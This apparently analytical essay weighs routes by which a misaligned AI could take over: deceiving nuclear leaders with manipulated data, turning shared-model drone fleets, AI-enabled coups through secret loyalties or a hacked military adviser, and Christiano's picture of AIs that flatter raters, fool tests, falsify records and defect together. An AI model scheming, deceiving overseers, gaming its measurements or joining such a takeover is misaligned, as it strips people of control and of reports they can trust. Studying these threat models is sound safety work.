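| A launch that a leader orders by mistake | The judgment of the leader and a few advisers | One person, or a few |
| No retaliation from one rival state | Nearly all its weapons, or every means of ordering their use | Dozens or hundreds |
| No retaliation from anyone | The same in every other nuclear state | Hundreds or more |

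Two-person rules and locks protect against a launch that no leader ordered. They do little to prevent a launch that a leader orders by mistake, because the order is genuine and the crews who would have blocked an intruder will carry it out.

Redundancy may protect nuclear command better against being disabled than against false alarms. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in a November 2025 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that the American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. An enemy would have to disable a great many of them to stop an order from getting through. An AI trying to cause a false alarm might need to interfere with only a few, although officials can more easily dismiss one sensor's warning if it conflicts with data from the others.

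### Handing over the decision, or deceiving whoever makes it

The simplest way for an AI to gain control of nuclear weapons would be for a government to hand it over, which AI Frontiers argues no government is likely to do. Political leaders tend to trust their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. A US defense law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Armed forces also have little use for AI here, because they want it for finding and hitting moving targets quickly, while nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions.

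In a King's College London experiment, language models playing national leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This is a reason not to give a model launch authority, but it doesn't make governments more likely to grant it, so such experiments are limited evidence about the risk of AI takeover.

The Soviet Union's Dead Hand is at least one partial counterexample. Winter-Levy described it as a system designed to retaliate automatically if it judged that an attack had destroyed the national command. If states came to fear that AI could help an enemy cut off their leaders, some might want a similar system. They might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which would give an AI more people to deceive and, Winter-Levy warns, raise the risk of accidents.

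An AI wouldn't need launch authority if it could mislead the person who has it. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers this kind of deception as well as deliberate delegation and unauthorized control. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* explains that the deception could be "soft", such as messages that persuade leaders that a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data.

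AI-generated images have already misled the leaders of nuclear powers, according to AI Frontiers, which gives examples from the United States and Pakistan. A leader who believed a false image would normally still have advisers and several warning systems to consult before ordering a nuclear attack, but might not have much time. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and weigh a response, and new missiles that maneuver around sensors could reduce this to less than ten.

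AI could also influence a leader through official channels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who noted that some components of nuclear command already use AI. They considered its use in weapons research less risky, but thought using it to support decisions could pose extreme risks. One panelist argued that slow human communication is useful in a crisis because it gives both sides time to calm down.

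The United States vets people who work with its nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program. In a paper for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment proposed expanding the program as AI spreads into nuclear command, partly because there are many reports of people whose behavior changed after they interacted with AI. An article in Foreign Affairs recommends that humans keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI systems from detecting patterns that don't exist or being misled by false signals.

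Deceiving a leader into launching nuclear weapons is probably the nuclear route to takeover that requires the fewest targets. But it would start a war without giving the AI control of either side. The deceived leader would still be in charge of the country and would have good reason to turn on the AI after discovering the deception.

### Why a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect

To conquer a nuclear-armed state by force, an attacker has to prevent retaliation. A state has a *secure second strike* if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. An attacker could try to remove this ability by destroying the whole arsenal at once, disabling the command networks, or shooting down whatever the victim launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with all three but probably won't make any of them reliable enough.

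Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal ships and aircraft. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could leave the attacker without a meaningful victory. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under netting. AI could search satellite images for these trucks much faster than human analysts can, but the defender could respond with cheap decoys. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Even destroying a government may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to strike back.

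Suppose a country has 300 weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300. To raise that to 95%, it would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each weapon. Conquest by force therefore requires a large number of attacks to all succeed, even for an attacker with far better technology.

How many weapons an attacker must destroy depends on how much retaliation it would accept. With the same 99% chance of destroying each weapon, there is about a 92% chance that no more than five survive. Winter-Levy says nuclear specialists disagree about whether it matters to limit retaliation without preventing it entirely. Most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, while US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

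An attacker would also have to act without a rehearsal. It can't practice destroying every submarine, and testing malicious software on a rival's command network might look like the start of a real attack. It could test the software on a model of the network, but such networks are secret, so the model might be wrong. Nobody could check a claim that an AI had located every enemy weapon, so a leader who acted on it would be risking the country.

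Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that deterrence will last. He lists six things an attacker must do:

- prevent the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack
- destroy its submarines
- destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its underground silos
- stop any missiles that survive
- overcome the moral and political taboo against using nuclear weapons

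Pimpale argues that the cost of doing all this has protected states so far, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 for one side only, that side would win.

Meeting one of Pimpale's six requirements can also make meeting another more likely. He expects a large network of radar satellites to help find both submarines and mobile launchers, for example. This helps an attacker, which needs to meet all six requirements at the same time. Missile defense makes the other tasks easier, because the attacker could still intercept some missiles it failed to destroy. If five missiles survived and the attacker had a 90% chance of stopping each one, it would stop all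 five about 59% of the time.

Building satellites and interceptors on this scale would take years, and rivals would probably notice. They could build more weapons, sabotage the leader's AI projects or try to negotiate. Winter-Levy is more worried about improvements that rivals can't see, such as better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects. He and Lalwani accept that extremely fast AI progress could create dangerous periods in which one state's weapons become vulnerable before it can adapt.

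Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a similar disagreement among other researchers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Edward Geist thinks AI might help states deceive each other about where their weapons are, which would strengthen deterrence.

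This debate is mostly about governments, and a misaligned AI would differ from them. It wouldn't need public approval or share the human taboo against nuclear weapons. Threatening a city might not deter it if its computers were somewhere else. States would also need to know whom to threaten, which could be difficult if the AI was acting through someone else's systems. The AI would still have to physically locate the weapons, as a government would.

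A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world". That may be true of a country that tries to impose its will from outside. Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against an AI working inside every nuclear state's government, because no state would use them against its own government.

### Autonomous forces with a common supplier

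An AI might not need to defeat an army in battle if it could turn the army's own weapons against it. Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, but thousands of drones running the same model might all malfunction or be turned against their own side at once. Taking control of the one company that supplies the model could then be enough to take control of much of a country's military strength.

Events in 2026 showed that the US military had come to depend heavily on one software supplier. In February, Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was one of only two large generative AI models available on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only one of the two that was among the most advanced. Fortune (2026) described Claude as having been the only model authorized there until recently, which seems to leave out the less advanced model.

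After a US raid in Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked the defense contractor Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Fortune that he then realized the software might fail or refuse to help during a future operation. He called this a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders. Anthropic was also refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to guide fully autonomous weapons.

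OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the government blacklisting Anthropic, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight leading AI developers, Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reported. But Michael told an audience that month that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work, Defense One reported.

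Michael feared that a model would stop working. A takeover would require the model to control weapons and use them for its own purposes, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude could have done that. But the episode does show that a large military can come to depend on one model before its leaders appreciate the risk.

Using several suppliers makes a total loss much less likely and a partial loss more likely. Suppose a military runs all its drones on one model, which has a 5% chance of being compromised. The military then has a 5% chance of losing control of the whole force. If it divides the drones equally among eight models, each with an independent 5% chance of being compromised, it has about a 34% chance of losing at least one group, but only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of losing a majority of the force.

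The second figure is far too optimistic if the models share flaws. Having eight suppliers is also less useful if each does a different job, because a military could buy from eight companies and still run every drone on the same model.

To take over, an AI that gained control of one country's drones would still need fuel, ammunition and repairs for them, which people provide today, and would have to deal with other countries' forces.

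### RAND's study of human extinction

Unlike armies, pathogens and climate-altering chemicals could kill people worldwide without anyone capturing a government. RAND's 2025 report examined both, along with nuclear war. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would have that goal. Only complete extinction counted, so a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would not have disproved the hypothesis.

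| Threat | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too spread out for the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to kill them all | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI took further action against them | Couldn't say whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out |
| Geoengineering | The AI would have to organize chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would bring it about |

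Human extinction looks very difficult to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The geoengineering scenario would take a few hundred million tons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, which is less than the world's annual plastic production but far more than one captured factory could make. An AI would need either many factories or many people who didn't understand what they were helping to make.

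RAND also identified four things an AI would need in any of the scenarios: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep running without people. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" but that it isn't absurd to think an AI could do it. The study therefore supports the view that an AI would face many obstacles to causing extinction, though most of them are physical and few are institutions it would have to capture.

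### Killing people and ruling them

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks, replied that RAND should have examined takeover instead of extinction. In its view, an AI would first take control of humanity, which requires much less killing. It could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time, if that were still its goal. The group also objected that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND considered.

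Its main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. Conquerors usually win by showing that resistance is hopeless, and they have little reason to kill the people they hope to govern.

The example supports the distinction between killing and ruling, but it makes ruling look too easy. The Dutch surrendered because a large army had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, or enough human followers to act as one. Germany lost control of the Netherlands five years later because other countries kept fighting. An AI that wanted permanent control would have to deal with every country that might resist, including the nuclear powers.

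The reply is strongest as an objection to taking comfort in RAND's conclusion. If an AI can take over without killing everyone, we learn little about how likely takeover is from evidence that extinction is hard. One reader defended RAND because it had deliberately chosen a narrow question, which is fair, but readers should then treat its answer as equally narrow.

An AI could damage less lethal targets without gaining lasting control too. In 2026 a writer with a background in space science considered what a superintelligent AI could do if it controlled hundreds of commercial satellites but had no physical presence on the ground. It could easily disrupt aviation, phone networks and broadcasts, and might use the disruption to force concessions. But most essential services have backups that could start working within hours to weeks, so the writer concluded that the AI would gain only temporary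 control in limited areas.

An AI might be able to threaten damage without causing it. A government that believed an AI could release a deadly disease might give in to its demands. But the AI would have to keep the threat credible for as long as it wanted to rule, while people searched for its computers and worked on vaccines and other defenses. It would also have to convince them that obeying was safer than fighting.

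### Whether an AI could survive without human industry

An AI with few targets within reach could still kill an enormous number of people with a pathogen that spreads by itself, because it wouldn't have to breach a single government. But the dead would include people who run power stations, make computer chips and repair data centers. RAND's report says that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have a reason to avoid killing that many people.

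Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this would protect us. He imagines that everyone dies and leaves behind one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and operates two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses, and each additional set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips can last for decades, so the AIs would have plenty of time to learn to make new ones. Byrnes thinks they could use a much simpler manufacturing process than today's, because they wouldn't need to make chips cheaply enough to sell.

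The robot population would grow as long as each robot helped to build more than one replacement before it wore out. Doubling every year would turn two robots into about two million in 20 years. If they broke down faster than they could build replacements, the project would end, probably quite soon if it started with only two. Byrnes expects a real AI to have many robots in different places, which would make an early accident less serious.

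Another participant replied that Byrnes was underestimating how much modern machines depend on supply chains, and that electricity grids would fail within days without people to maintain them, cutting off the AI's power long before it had rebuilt anything. This participant had earlier guessed that an AI without an automated economy would need at least 300 years before it could sustain robot production. Byrnes pointed out that his hypothetical AI didn't use the grid, and the participant then agreed that an AI powered only by its own solar panels could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

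After that concession, Byrnes and his opponent still disagreed about how much computing power an AI would need. Byrnes expects future AI to need perhaps one chip to do the work of one person. His opponent thinks the first AIs capable of a takeover will need far more, because early versions of a technology are usually inefficient. An AI that needs a large data center can't run on the solar panels from a few roofs.

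The thought experiment also removes people in the most convenient way for the AI. A real pandemic would take time and leave survivors, some of whom might work out what had happened. They could easily stop two robots collecting solar panels. Students can build a cheap remote-controlled robot that vacuums or makes coffee, but it is much harder for a robot to build another one from scavenged parts. Byrnes's argument shows that an AI could in principle outlive human industry, but it would need capable robots and a safe place to keep them before it attacked.

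Byrnes thinks a superintelligent AI could prepare quickly by stealing money, breaking into most of the world's computers and getting people to work for it through payment, persuasion or threats. His opponent accepts that such an AI could exploit existing industry, but expects that replacing it would take a long time. An AI might instead wait to attack until people had automated the economy and it no longer needed them, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*.

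An AI with a pathogen and a few well-hidden robots might need almost no other targets if Byrnes is right about computing power. If his opponent is right, the AI would first need mines, factories and power stations that could run without people. Capturing all of them would be a huge task, but the AI wouldn't have to if their owners had already put it in charge.

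## What coups show about seizing a state through a few targets

Coups are the best historical evidence that a small group can take over a state after capturing very little of it. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Neither force could have defeated the rest of its country's army, but both succeeded because those troops didn't stop them.

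A 1960s handbook on coups by the strategist Edward Luttwak describes how plotters gain control of a small but critical part of the state, then use it to cut the government off from the rest. Controlling a few commanders, government buildings and broadcasting stations might be enough. If an AI could do the same, one already working inside a defense ministry might need only a handful of further targets to take over the country.

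### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the chief executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By late 2024 their dataset listed 491 attempts since 1950, of which almost exactly half (245) had succeeded. The rate varies a lot between countries. Nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded, and none of Venezuela's 13 did. *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, roughly half of them successful, and fewer attempts in recent decades.

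This doesn't mean any group of well-placed insiders has an even chance of taking over its country. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to an open attempt, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. If the authorities stopped 60% of real plots before an attempt, and half of the rest succeeded, only 20% of real plots would succeed. Plotters also choose when to act, so the attempts in the dataset probably had better prospects than those people considered and abandoned.

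Most of the evidence also comes from countries with weak institutions. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports that 80% of sub-Saharan African countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67% of Latin American and 50% of Asian countries. Mature democracies rarely have coup attempts, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. The dataset also excludes "self-coups", in which a sitting leader illegally seizes extra powers, so it doesn't show how often those succeed.

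Finally, holding power for a week is a much lower bar than the lasting control that defines a takeover.

### Why officers join

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarizes Luttwak's view that a coup is much like a battle, in which the side with better secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactics is likely to win. Other writers treat a coup more like an election, in which each side tries to persuade undecided officers that its cause is right.

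The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both views. *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He studied seven attempts in Ghana in particular depth. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side they expected to win, both for their own sake and because they didn't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause.

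Singh therefore describes a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing. Suppose an officer prefers the government. He values a government victory at 10 if he backed the government and a successful coup at 8 if he joined the coup, and being on the losing side is worth 0 to him. If he thinks the coup's chance of success is $p$, he joins when

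$$8p > 10(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above about 56%. An officer with the opposite preference joins when $p$ is above about 44%. Their politics affect what they do only if they think the chance is between 44% and 56%. Plotters who can convince both officers that the coup is 60% likely to succeed will get both of them.

This explains why plotters are keen to capture radio and television stations. Singh thinks they should use the broadcast to announce that they have already won and that almost everyone in the military supports them, rather than to justify their cause. The announcement may become true if enough officers believe it, which Singh calls "making a fact". A public broadcast is especially useful because each officer knows that the others have heard it too. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, but Singh thinks it failed because the plotters' message was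 garbled.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, and he argues that generals are better able to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. But Sutton (2016), reviewing the book, points out that generals may also command more force. Singh's other main statistical evidence is that coups are more likely to succeed after past successes, but this pattern also has other possible explanations.

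Some of the case studies are ambiguous too. Singh uses a 1967 attempt in Ghana to show how far plotters can get by confusing senior officers about what is happening. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that the attempt collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than the plotters' message.

### Moscow in 1991 and Chile in 1973

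In August 1991, hardliners deposed the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, for three days. According to The Strategy Bridge, all the high-level officers supported the plotters, who had far more power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that portrayed the plotters as decrepit old generals whose troops were leaving them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

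Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende on September 11, 1973. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses this coup as a historical analogue for a sudden AI takeover, because a powerful group with different goals coordinated in secret and quickly took control of an established state. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% six months before the coup, but this didn't protect him. The army, navy, air force and national police acted together, and their commanders then ruled as a junta.

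| | Moscow, August 1991 | Chile, September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| What the plotters captured | The president, with the support of the top officers | The presidential palace and the command of every armed service |
| Who still had to comply | The troops sent against the parliament, other officers, officials and the public | Soldiers and police in every service, officials and the public |
| What decided the result | The plotters expected their own troops to disobey | Undecided officers had no large loyal force to join |
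| How long it lasted | Three days | 17 years |

Moscow is better evidence for Singh's theory than Chile is. In Moscow the side with more force lost, which is hard to explain if a coup is a battle. Chile fits Singh's theory and Luttwak's account equally well, because armed forces that act together have both overwhelming force and the appearance of certain victory.

In both cases the plotters captured few targets but needed a great many people to go along with them. Chile's rulers reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands during their 17 years in power. They could seize the palace in a day, but to stay in power they needed soldiers, police and officials to keep carrying out their orders.

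If all these people decided independently, coups would rarely succeed, because even if each of 50 commanders were likely to stand aside, at least one would almost certainly resist. Real coups succeed much more often, partly because some need fewer commanders, but also because commanders watch each other, and a convincing broadcast can win over many of them at once. Commanders' dependence on each other can also ruin a coup. In Moscow, a belief that the troops were deserting was enough to stop plotters who had the advantage in force.

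### People whose word settles the matter

Singh concludes that ideology and civilians have little effect on whether a coup succeeds. Orbach, a historian who has studied coups in Germany and Japan, thinks this is overstated and suspects that Singh's choice of period and heavy reliance on Ghana skewed the results.

In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. They told other officers that the whole army had joined them, and this worked for a few hours. Once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of their supporters deserted. Both sides had assumed from the start that soldiers devoted to Hitler wouldn't follow anyone else while he lived. In the earlier example, an officer devoted to the current leader might value a successful coup at 1 instead of 8, and would then join only if he thought it more than 91% likely to succeed.

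In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In 2016, plotters in Turkey seized a major television station, as Singh would have recommended. But they failed to kill President Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and every major opposition party denounced the coup.

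These cases are consistent with the idea that a coup is a coordination game, since Hitler's survival, the emperor's order and Erdoğan's call all changed what other people expected to happen. But they show that the decisive target may be a person whose word everyone accepts, and that plotters can capture a capital city or a television station without controlling that person. An AI might try to silence or imitate such a person. The Turkish case suggests that silencing them would be difficult in a country with so many ways to communicate, and a convincing imitation would work only until the real person appeared.

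### Replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs

Davidson and Finnveden, who both took part in the debate over Buterin's essay, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could remove the main obstacle coup plotters have always faced, which is the need for other people's cooperation. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems did these jobs, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize a state without persuading anyone else to help.

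Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state presses for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on to its successors, until the army buys weapons that run on them.
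- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. They use it to break into the army's autonomous systems, or to build a force of their own in secret.

These can reinforce each other. An executive with openly loyal AI researchers, for example, could use them to put secret loyalties into models for other customers.

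One of their scenarios doesn't need any robots. Most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it, and it tells everyone at the same time that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. The plotters then take the main government buildings without serious opposition. This resembles Singh's radio broadcast but is more persuasive, because each officer gets the message from an adviser he already trusts. It might be weaker in one respect, because an officer who gets a private message can't see that his colleagues have received it too, although he could guess this if he knew that they all used the same system.

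A plotter with automated forces would still face some uncertainty. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are unlikely to deploy AI trained to take part in coups. They think militaries are more likely to deploy AI with no training on coups, and nobody could be sure whether it would obey an order to start one. The Moscow plotters had the same problem with their soldiers. But a plotter with a copy of the model could test it thousands of times in private. Nobody can rehearse a coup that often with human soldiers without one of them reporting it.

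The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields. Open and secret loyalties matter most once governments and armies have deployed such systems widely. Exclusive access also requires a large gap between the leading developer and everyone else, but the leader has recently changed every few weeks. Davidson replies that progress could become much faster. He estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce the equivalent of three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

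Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so an army that had automated only some of its forces could still be at risk. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy military AI from several providers.

### A misaligned AI as the plotter

The plotters in these scenarios are human, but much of the argument also applies to a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues compare secret loyalty, which somebody instills on purpose, to *scheming*, in which an AI hides goals it acquired by accident during training. A military AI with hidden goals of its own could pass the same tests as a secretly loyal one and turn on its owners just as suddenly. This could happen without any executive plotting it, if the developers failed to notice the hidden goals.

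AI agents may also follow each other much as officers do. They did so in July's attack on Hugging Face. If many of an army's machines ran the same model, a few that rebelled might quickly bring in the rest. Human officers would probably be harder to win over, because they have different backgrounds and reasons to refuse.

An AI would have much more trouble with the people it hadn't replaced. A president who stages a coup already has legal authority, and a general has a rank that soldiers are used to obeying. Both can appear on television and promise order. An AI holds no office and nobody is used to taking orders from one, so courts, banks and foreign governments would have no obvious reason to treat its instructions as valid.

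The officers' incentives would be different too. Singh's officers avoid fighting partly because both sides belong to the same nation and neither wants to ruin it with a civil war. They can expect to go on living under whoever wins. If they thought an AI's victory would mean permanent subjection or death, they would gain very little by joining the winning side. They would behave more like the German officers devoted to Hitler, and fight unless the AI's victory looked almost certain. An AI that announced itself as the new ruler would therefore lose much of the advantage that small groups of human plotters have had.

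An AI could avoid this by working behind a human leader. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone might stage a coup using AI systems without knowing that they are misaligned. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves. The leader would hold office, appear in public and make promises, while the AI provided the force. If he had also replaced his soldiers and officials with AI, few people would be left to protect him when the systems stopped obeying.

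This route needs at least one ambitious person in the right position, and such people are probably not rare. But that person would have good reason to check whether the AI would obey him, since his life would depend on it. Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, so the AI would have to deceive its ally as well as everyone else.

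### One state among many

A coup captures one state. Other states keep their own armies, AI systems and, in some cases, nuclear weapons, and they may intervene. Davidson and colleagues list Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew the president in the 1960s, as an example of a successful coup by a small force. But French troops put him back in office within days.

If an AI had to capture three major powers by separate coups, each with an independent 50% chance of success, it would capture all three 12.5% of the time. For all nine nuclear-armed states, the chance would be about 0.2%. These figures are too high, because the 50% rate comes mostly from coups in countries that are much easier to take over, and because one AI-led coup would alarm every other government. The chance would be higher if the states' forces depended on one developer's models, since the AI might then be able to act in several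 countries at once.

Davidson and colleagues think one coup might still be enough if it happened in the country that led the world in AI, currently the United States. Its new rulers could stop other countries from building powerful AI, develop weapons that changed the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or grow their economy so fast that nobody could keep up. But if they controlled only one state, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent. So seizing one state would be enough only if its lead was already very large, or if other countries gave it time to build one.

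Without such a lead, a captured state would still be a very valuable stepping stone. It would provide the protected "AI headquarters" that Karnofsky thought a population of AIs would need, along with power stations, factories, tax revenue and an army to defend them. Foreign governments often deal with whoever controls a country's capital, however they took control. They might trade for years with a human ruler who took orders from an AI, though they would be much less likely to if they knew about the AI.

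## Many systems handed over to AI by their owners

An AI could take over without staging a coup or stealing its own weights if companies, armies and governments had already put it in charge of their work. This kind of takeover requires many systems, since the AI must control a large part of the economy and the state, but the AI would not have to capture them because their owners would have handed them over.

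### Why many AI systems might fail together

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centers, write most computer code, manage most investment firms and would fight any war. People who work in these fields rely on AI to understand what is going on. AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people are too slow and understand too little of the work.

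Christiano expects a world like this even if things go well. The AIs could then take over if they all acted together, so safety would depend on whether they wanted to. When he gave the talk, he thought people would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning turned on them at once. People's chances get worse as owners hand more work over to AI.

The AIs might try to take over because of how people train them. When people can't follow an AI's decisions, they have to train it by letting it act, measuring the results and rewarding the ones they like. The AI may then learn to corrupt the measurements. It could flatter the person who rates it, write code that fools a test, or falsify records. In the extreme case, it would disempower everyone who might later correct its score. If developers catch and penalize a small deception, the AI may learn to be honest or to deceive people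 only when they can't catch it, and Christiano doesn't know which.

One misbehaving AI would be a minor problem in this world, because the others would oppose it or alert people. But if developers train the leading systems in similar ways, those systems may share a fault. Each would behave well while a takeover was sure to fail, but might misbehave once one could succeed. An AI benefits from joining only if enough others join too, so the situation is stable if either every AI behaves because it expects the others to stop it, or every AI rebels because it expects the others to rebel. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup, and the AIs' incentives resemble those of Singh's officers.

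Suppose ten AI systems each run an essential service. Each has a threshold, the number of other systems that must defect before it does. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first system defects unprompted, which triggers the second, and so on until all ten have defected. If the second system's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others are unchanged, only the first system defects, and people have one service to repair.

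Then suppose a war makes it harder for people to respond, which lowers every threshold by one. The first defection now brings in two more systems, and those bring in the rest. The systems are almost the same in all three cases, so people who tested them one at a time would learn little about whether a single defection would spread.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) calls this a "correlated automation failure". He expects it to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption pushes others into conditions that their training didn't cover, and frightened people make things worse. It could also happen without obvious destruction. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignore an order, as do the forces they send to deal with the problem. One reader of the essay stressed that any effective army would be robotic by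 then. The AIs would therefore hold overwhelming military force without having conquered anyone.

Smaller failures could warn people. An AI that only wanted brief control of its own computer would probably misbehave where people could see it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. But Christiano worries that developers will simply train such behavior away. The AIs might then conclude that people catch small misdeeds and that only a very large one is worth attempting. He puts the probability of outcomes like these in the tens of percent, but if the problem is real, he expects researchers to find clear experimental evidence of it before they happen.

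### Three sources of breadth

An AI could gain control of many institutions by breaching them separately, by receiving authority from their owners, or by being the one model they all use.

| Source of breadth | Assumption | Chance of controlling all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate breaches | Each breach has an independent 50% chance of success | About 1 in a million |
| Delegation to 20 unrelated AIs | No breaches, but each AI has an independent 50% chance of joining a takeover | About 1 in a million |
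| Delegation to one shared model | No breaches, and a 5% chance that the model has hidden goals and acts on them everywhere | 5% |

AIs don't need to break into systems that their owners have handed over to them, but they still have to act together. Using the same model at all 20 institutions removes this obstacle, because the same hidden goals can then cause every institution to fail. An AI that had taken control of its developer from within could deliberately create this situation by putting the same goals into every customer's copy.

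Real cases probably fall between the last two rows. Institutions buy from several developers, but the developers use similar methods, and AIs with different goals may still join a takeover once it looks likely to succeed. Similarly, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layering several safety techniques gives less protection if the techniques tend to fail together.

### Small disruptions that add up

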